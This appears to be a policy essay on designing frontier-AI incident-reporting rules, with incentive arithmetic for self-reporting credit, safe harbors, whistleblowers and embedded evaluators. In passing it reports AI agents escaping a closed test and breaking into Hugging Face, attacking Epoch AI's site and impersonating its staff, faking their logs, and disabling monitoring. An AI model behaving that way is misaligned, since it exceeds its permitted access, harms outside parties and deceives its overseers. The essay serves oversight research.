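This matters if the incidents were avoidable. In *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, Thallam (2026) blames recent testing failures on faulty test environments that years-old cybersecurity standards could have prevented. An authority could refuse credit to companies that were reckless or had failed to fix the same problem before. It could also start with markers and offer credit only if markers alone brought in too few reports.

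Credit could shrink gradually instead of ending at a deadline. Suppose reporting costs 40 on the day of discovery and 3 more for each week of delay, up to 70. In the breach example, the company at first gained 2.4 by waiting a week and lost 1.8. The shrinking credit would raise that loss to about 4.7, so the company would report immediately.

A gradual scale also gives late companies a reason to report. If h is 4%, staying silent has a net expected cost of 60. Under the gradual scale, reporting costs less than that for the first six weeks. If the credit ended after one week, reporting would cost 70 for a company that missed the deadline, so it would stay silent.

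A company with a very small risk of exposure would not report under either schedule. At an h of 1%, the expected loss from a week's silence is no more than the value of another week's investigation, even at a cost of 40. A marker would help here, because the company could report and keep investigating.

Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, suggested a voluntary scheme in which each developer would pay a bond before joining and get it back in stages if it took part in good faith. For a mandatory scheme, they proposed safe harbors from liability, anticipating part of the current debate by two years.

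A bond is easier to collect than a fine because the money has already left the company. But returning it in stages weakens the incentive. Once the developer gets back half of a bond of 30, F falls from 130 to 115 and the threshold rises from 2.8% to 3.8%. The scheme would work better if developers had to keep the full amount on deposit while they trained frontier models. If the scheme is voluntary, a developer with something to hide can refuse to join.

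### Near misses: a duty or a voluntary channel?

In *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief for the AI governance research group GovAI, Zaheed Kara argues that existing laws do not reliably bring incidents to light or make companies learn from them. OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face break-in, but EU rules did not require an independent investigation or make OpenAI share the lessons with other developers.

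The brief recommends that governments:

- require reports of near misses
- cover incidents during training, testing and internal use
- require independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses
- make it easier to trace an AI agent to whoever is responsible for it
- specify what data developers must keep
- pilot safe harbors to encourage candid, early reports
- make developers plan fixes, check that they carry them out, and spread the lessons across the industry

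The near-miss duty and the safe harbor each work only with the other. In the aviation example, a company with a near miss had a 1% weekly chance of exposure and would lose 20 if caught. Suppose a safe harbor cuts its loss from reporting to 5. Waiting a week still gains it 1.05, mostly from further investigation, while the risk of exposure adds an expected loss of only 0.15. If a short notice removes the gain from investigating first, waiting gains only 0.05 and the company reports.

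A fixed deadline can also work if the company gets no protection after it. With g at 1%, a company that has finished investigating can expect to lose 10 by keeping quiet and 5 by reporting in time. But if hiding a near miss were legal and exposure meant a loss of only 5, the company could expect to lose only 2.5 by keeping quiet and would not use the safe harbor.

Aviation's ten-day reporting deadline would be too long for AI. If the ten days had started on July 5, OpenAI could have reported on July 15, two days after the break-in at Hugging Face ended, and still kept its protection.

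The Frontier Model Forum disagrees with GovAI about how to collect near misses. It distinguishes formal incident reports, which a company sends to an authority after a defined event, from information sharing, an ongoing exchange among developers, governments and researchers. It thinks voluntary sharing is generally better for near misses, because broad reporting duties could make serious warnings harder to spot, and companies would share less if doing so could trigger a duty to report.

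Since March 2025, the Forum's members have had an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The agreement limits how members can use what they learn. The Forum reports that it has led to concrete safety improvements, but gives no figures. Members would have to comply with any broader reporting duty, so they have an interest in keeping near-miss reporting voluntary.

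Events in the summer of 2026 are some evidence against relying on private warnings alone. Anthropic searched its own records only after OpenAI's public announcement in July, so any earlier private warning had evidently not been enough to prompt a search. A reasonable compromise would be to require companies to report a short list of near misses, such as a model escaping a closed test or disabling its monitoring, and to leave everything else to voluntary sharing.

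### Employees who complain internally first

A reward for employees would matter most for incidents that few people know about. Suppose only three employees know, and each has a 0.2% chance of reporting in any week. Together they bring h to 0.6%, just below the threshold for a company with both a marker and credit. If a reward doubles each employee's chance, h rises to 1.2%, which is above the threshold, so the company reports.

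To keep employees from bypassing the security team, the reward program could date a claim from the employee's internal complaint, as the SEC does if the employee reports to it within 120 days. But 120 days is much too long for AI incidents. An OpenAI employee who complained internally on May 26 about agents reaching the internet could have waited until September 23 to tell the authority and still had the claim dated May 26. With a two-week limit, the employee would have had to tell the authority by June 9, about a month before the break-in.

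The company could get the same two weeks to report and still keep its credit. A longer period would repeat the problem with the Department of Justice's exception, under which a company has less to fear from an employee who reports first. The employee should also keep the right to an award after the company files a marker. Otherwise the company could file a vague notice and leave its employees with no financial reason to report what it left out.

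### Victims who can identify the agent

Adopting GovAI's recommendation on tracing agents would raise h from outside the company. If victims such as Hugging Face could identify a developer from its agents' traffic, the developer would have to assume that any victim who noticed an attack could name it as the source.

Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, describes an incident that both sides knew about. In October, the evaluation company Trajectory Labs gave AI agents an impossible task, and the agents attacked the live website of the research group Epoch AI and impersonated its staff. Nobody was harmed and no regulator required a report, but both organizations published detailed accounts on the same day. Neely attributes their candor to each being certain that the other would publish. However, both are small organizations that depend on their reputations for openness,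 so their behavior is weak evidence of how a large developer would act.

Tracing helps less when nobody is supervising the model. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites a University of Toronto demonstration that publicly available models running on local machines could power a self-spreading program that adapts to each device. The model's developer might never see such an attack, so an authority would also need reports from victims and independent researchers.

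### What the company should have known

A company can get around any of these rules by not searching for incidents. In the earlier example, a company that had not searched paid 40 if someone else exposed an incident, and searching became worthwhile only if that payment rose above about 53. Suppose the deadline starts when the company should have known about the incident, and a company that should have known pays the full 100. To make searching worthwhile, the authority would have to prove that the company should have known in only about 22% of the cases where someone else exposes an incident.

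This trigger is less predictable than one based on actual knowledge, because after a disaster almost any ignored alert looks like an obvious warning. The authority could reduce disputes by listing events that always start the reporting period, such as a model reaching the internet from a closed test. Under that rule, OpenAI's reporting period for the test escape would have started in late May.

OpenAI's own policy shows why the trigger matters. The company published a framework for reporting misalignment in September, when it disclosed six more incidents (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*). It promised to disclose incidents within six to twelve days, according to *OpenAI Gives Itself Six Days to Confess AI Safety Failures* (2026), from the newsletter The Business Index. That target is demanding once a company recognizes an incident, but OpenAI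 had taken months to discover or disclose the four incidents it announced in October.

Enforcing a should-have-known rule also requires evidence. If a company can delete its test logs after a month, it may destroy the only proof that it missed a warning. Keeping the logs longer lowers g and gives evaluators more to search. In August, Anthropic was able to find its January intrusion because it still had the records.

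The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to keep documentation about serious incidents for at least five years, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. A developer might not realize that an incident is serious until much later, so the requirement should also cover ordinary test logs. These logs need to be kept where the models can't access them, since METR found that OpenAI's agents had faked parts of their logs. Keeping logs for years is also risky, because they can contain private data and instructions that attackers could use.

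### Evaluators inside the companies

An external evaluator embedded at a developer can find incidents that victims never notice. The evaluation company Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing only finished models could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants to do embedded evaluations itself, but the incident's timing supports its argument.

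In October 2026, Anthropic gave a METR team access similar to an employee's, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. Anthropic can remove confidential information, but METR can disclose the removal and whether the findings depend on what is missing.

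METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers could therefore see METR's conclusions but could not check much of the reasoning behind them.

In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR found the pilot much more restrictive (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the program falls short of Altman's promise.

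The terms differ between assessors. Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) emphasizes Apollo's right to publicly explain the limits on its work. Under further terms that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI can't request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavorable, but Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

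Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot in which Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce can't publish results about such models, but it will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI says an internal research model did most of the damage at Hugging Face, so Transluce could find a similar problem and be unable to tell the public.

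These publication limits can decide whether an evaluator changes the company's behavior. Suppose h is 3% without evaluators, and an evaluator has a 5% chance of finding the incident in any week. If the evaluator can publish every finding, h rises to 7.9%, above the company's threshold of 5.7%. If it can publish only two in five findings, h is 4.9% and the company still waits.

If an evaluator publishes only at the end of a four-month assessment, the company can wait until shortly before then to report an incident. OpenAI will also see Transluce's report before release. To press companies to report sooner, a law could let evaluators report incidents confidentially to the authority as soon as they find them, and give the company credit only if it reports first. The law would also have to protect evaluators from retaliation, such as losing access.

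### Promises that bind only one authority

A company may report to one authority and then be penalized by another that never promised to waive its penalties. In the earlier example, reporting costs the company 70 (R), including 25 in official penalties. If federal agencies control 10 of that 25 and waive it, R falls to 60 and the threshold to 4%. If state authorities also waive their 15, R falls to 45 and the threshold to about 2.6%.

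The White House task force's reported advice to limit liability has this weakness, and California is already using OpenAI's admissions against the company in court. According to Emergent, the limits would last 12 months, possibly longer. If protection is the same throughout the year, a company also has little extra reason to report in the first month instead of the eleventh.

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that in October the task force put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a process for AI companies to report incidents. The next day, NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training. A federal process could offer markers without a new law, but protecting companies from state penalties would require an act of Congress. CIRCIA's limits on how authorities can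 use a company's report are a useful model.

Private lawsuits and publicity make up much of the remaining cost, but removing them would hide incidents from people who need to know. A safe harbor should therefore not delay warnings to victims or users in danger. The authority could publish the rest after a fixed period. If confidentiality removed 25 from the cost of reporting, as in the earlier example, and later publication restored half of that, the threshold would be about 3.7% instead of 2.6%. Some companies would report later as a result, but the public would eventually learn what happened. Publicity also deters carelessness, so permanent secrecy would weaken deterrence, as a lower fine would.

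### Dangerous capabilities need a different rule

A developer that discovers a dangerous capability may have done nothing wrong, so it may face no penalty that credit for self-reporting could reduce. Rewarding the first company to report such a capability could also encourage developers to publicize frightening results as evidence that they are ahead.

Reporting a capability often hurts the developer mainly by helping its rivals. Suppose the developer would lose 10 if someone else exposed the capability and 8 if it warned the public itself, and waiting has no investigative value. With g at 1%, the developer warns the public only if h exceeds 4% a week. If it would lose only 2 by notifying the government confidentially, it does so once h exceeds about 0.25% a week.

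But a warning about a capability soon becomes moot, because other developers catch up. If rivals would match this capability in about six months, g is closer to 4%, and the threshold is 16% for the public warning and 1% for the confidential notice. So a slow or public process would fail to bring in warnings about many capabilities while the warnings were still useful.

Kolt and colleagues propose sharing evidence of dangerous capabilities with governments, independent experts and other developers that contribute information of their own. This exchange gives developers a reason to join, but it could also show rivals which developer is ahead, which is the problem in Ding's model. Removing the company's name may not help if the tests reveal who ran them. For the most sensitive findings, it would be safer to tell the government first and share only the defensive lessons with other developers.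 Kolt and colleagues also warn that a duty to disclose test results could discourage rigorous testing, so the rule should require certain tests as well as reports.

AI companies had made only limited voluntary promises to share information about risks when the Future of Life Institute reviewed them in November 2025. Anthropic had promised to tell the US government if a model needed stronger protections than its ASL-2 safety standard. Google DeepMind said it aimed to share information about models that posed a serious unmitigated risk to the public. The institute found no comparable commitment from OpenAI, Meta or xAI.

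A better rule might require a confidential notice within a few days of a model crossing a published capability threshold, with a penalty only for hiding the result. But it is difficult to decide when a model has crossed the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI development. Under a rule tied to the threshold, the two interpretations could have led to deadlines almost four months apart.
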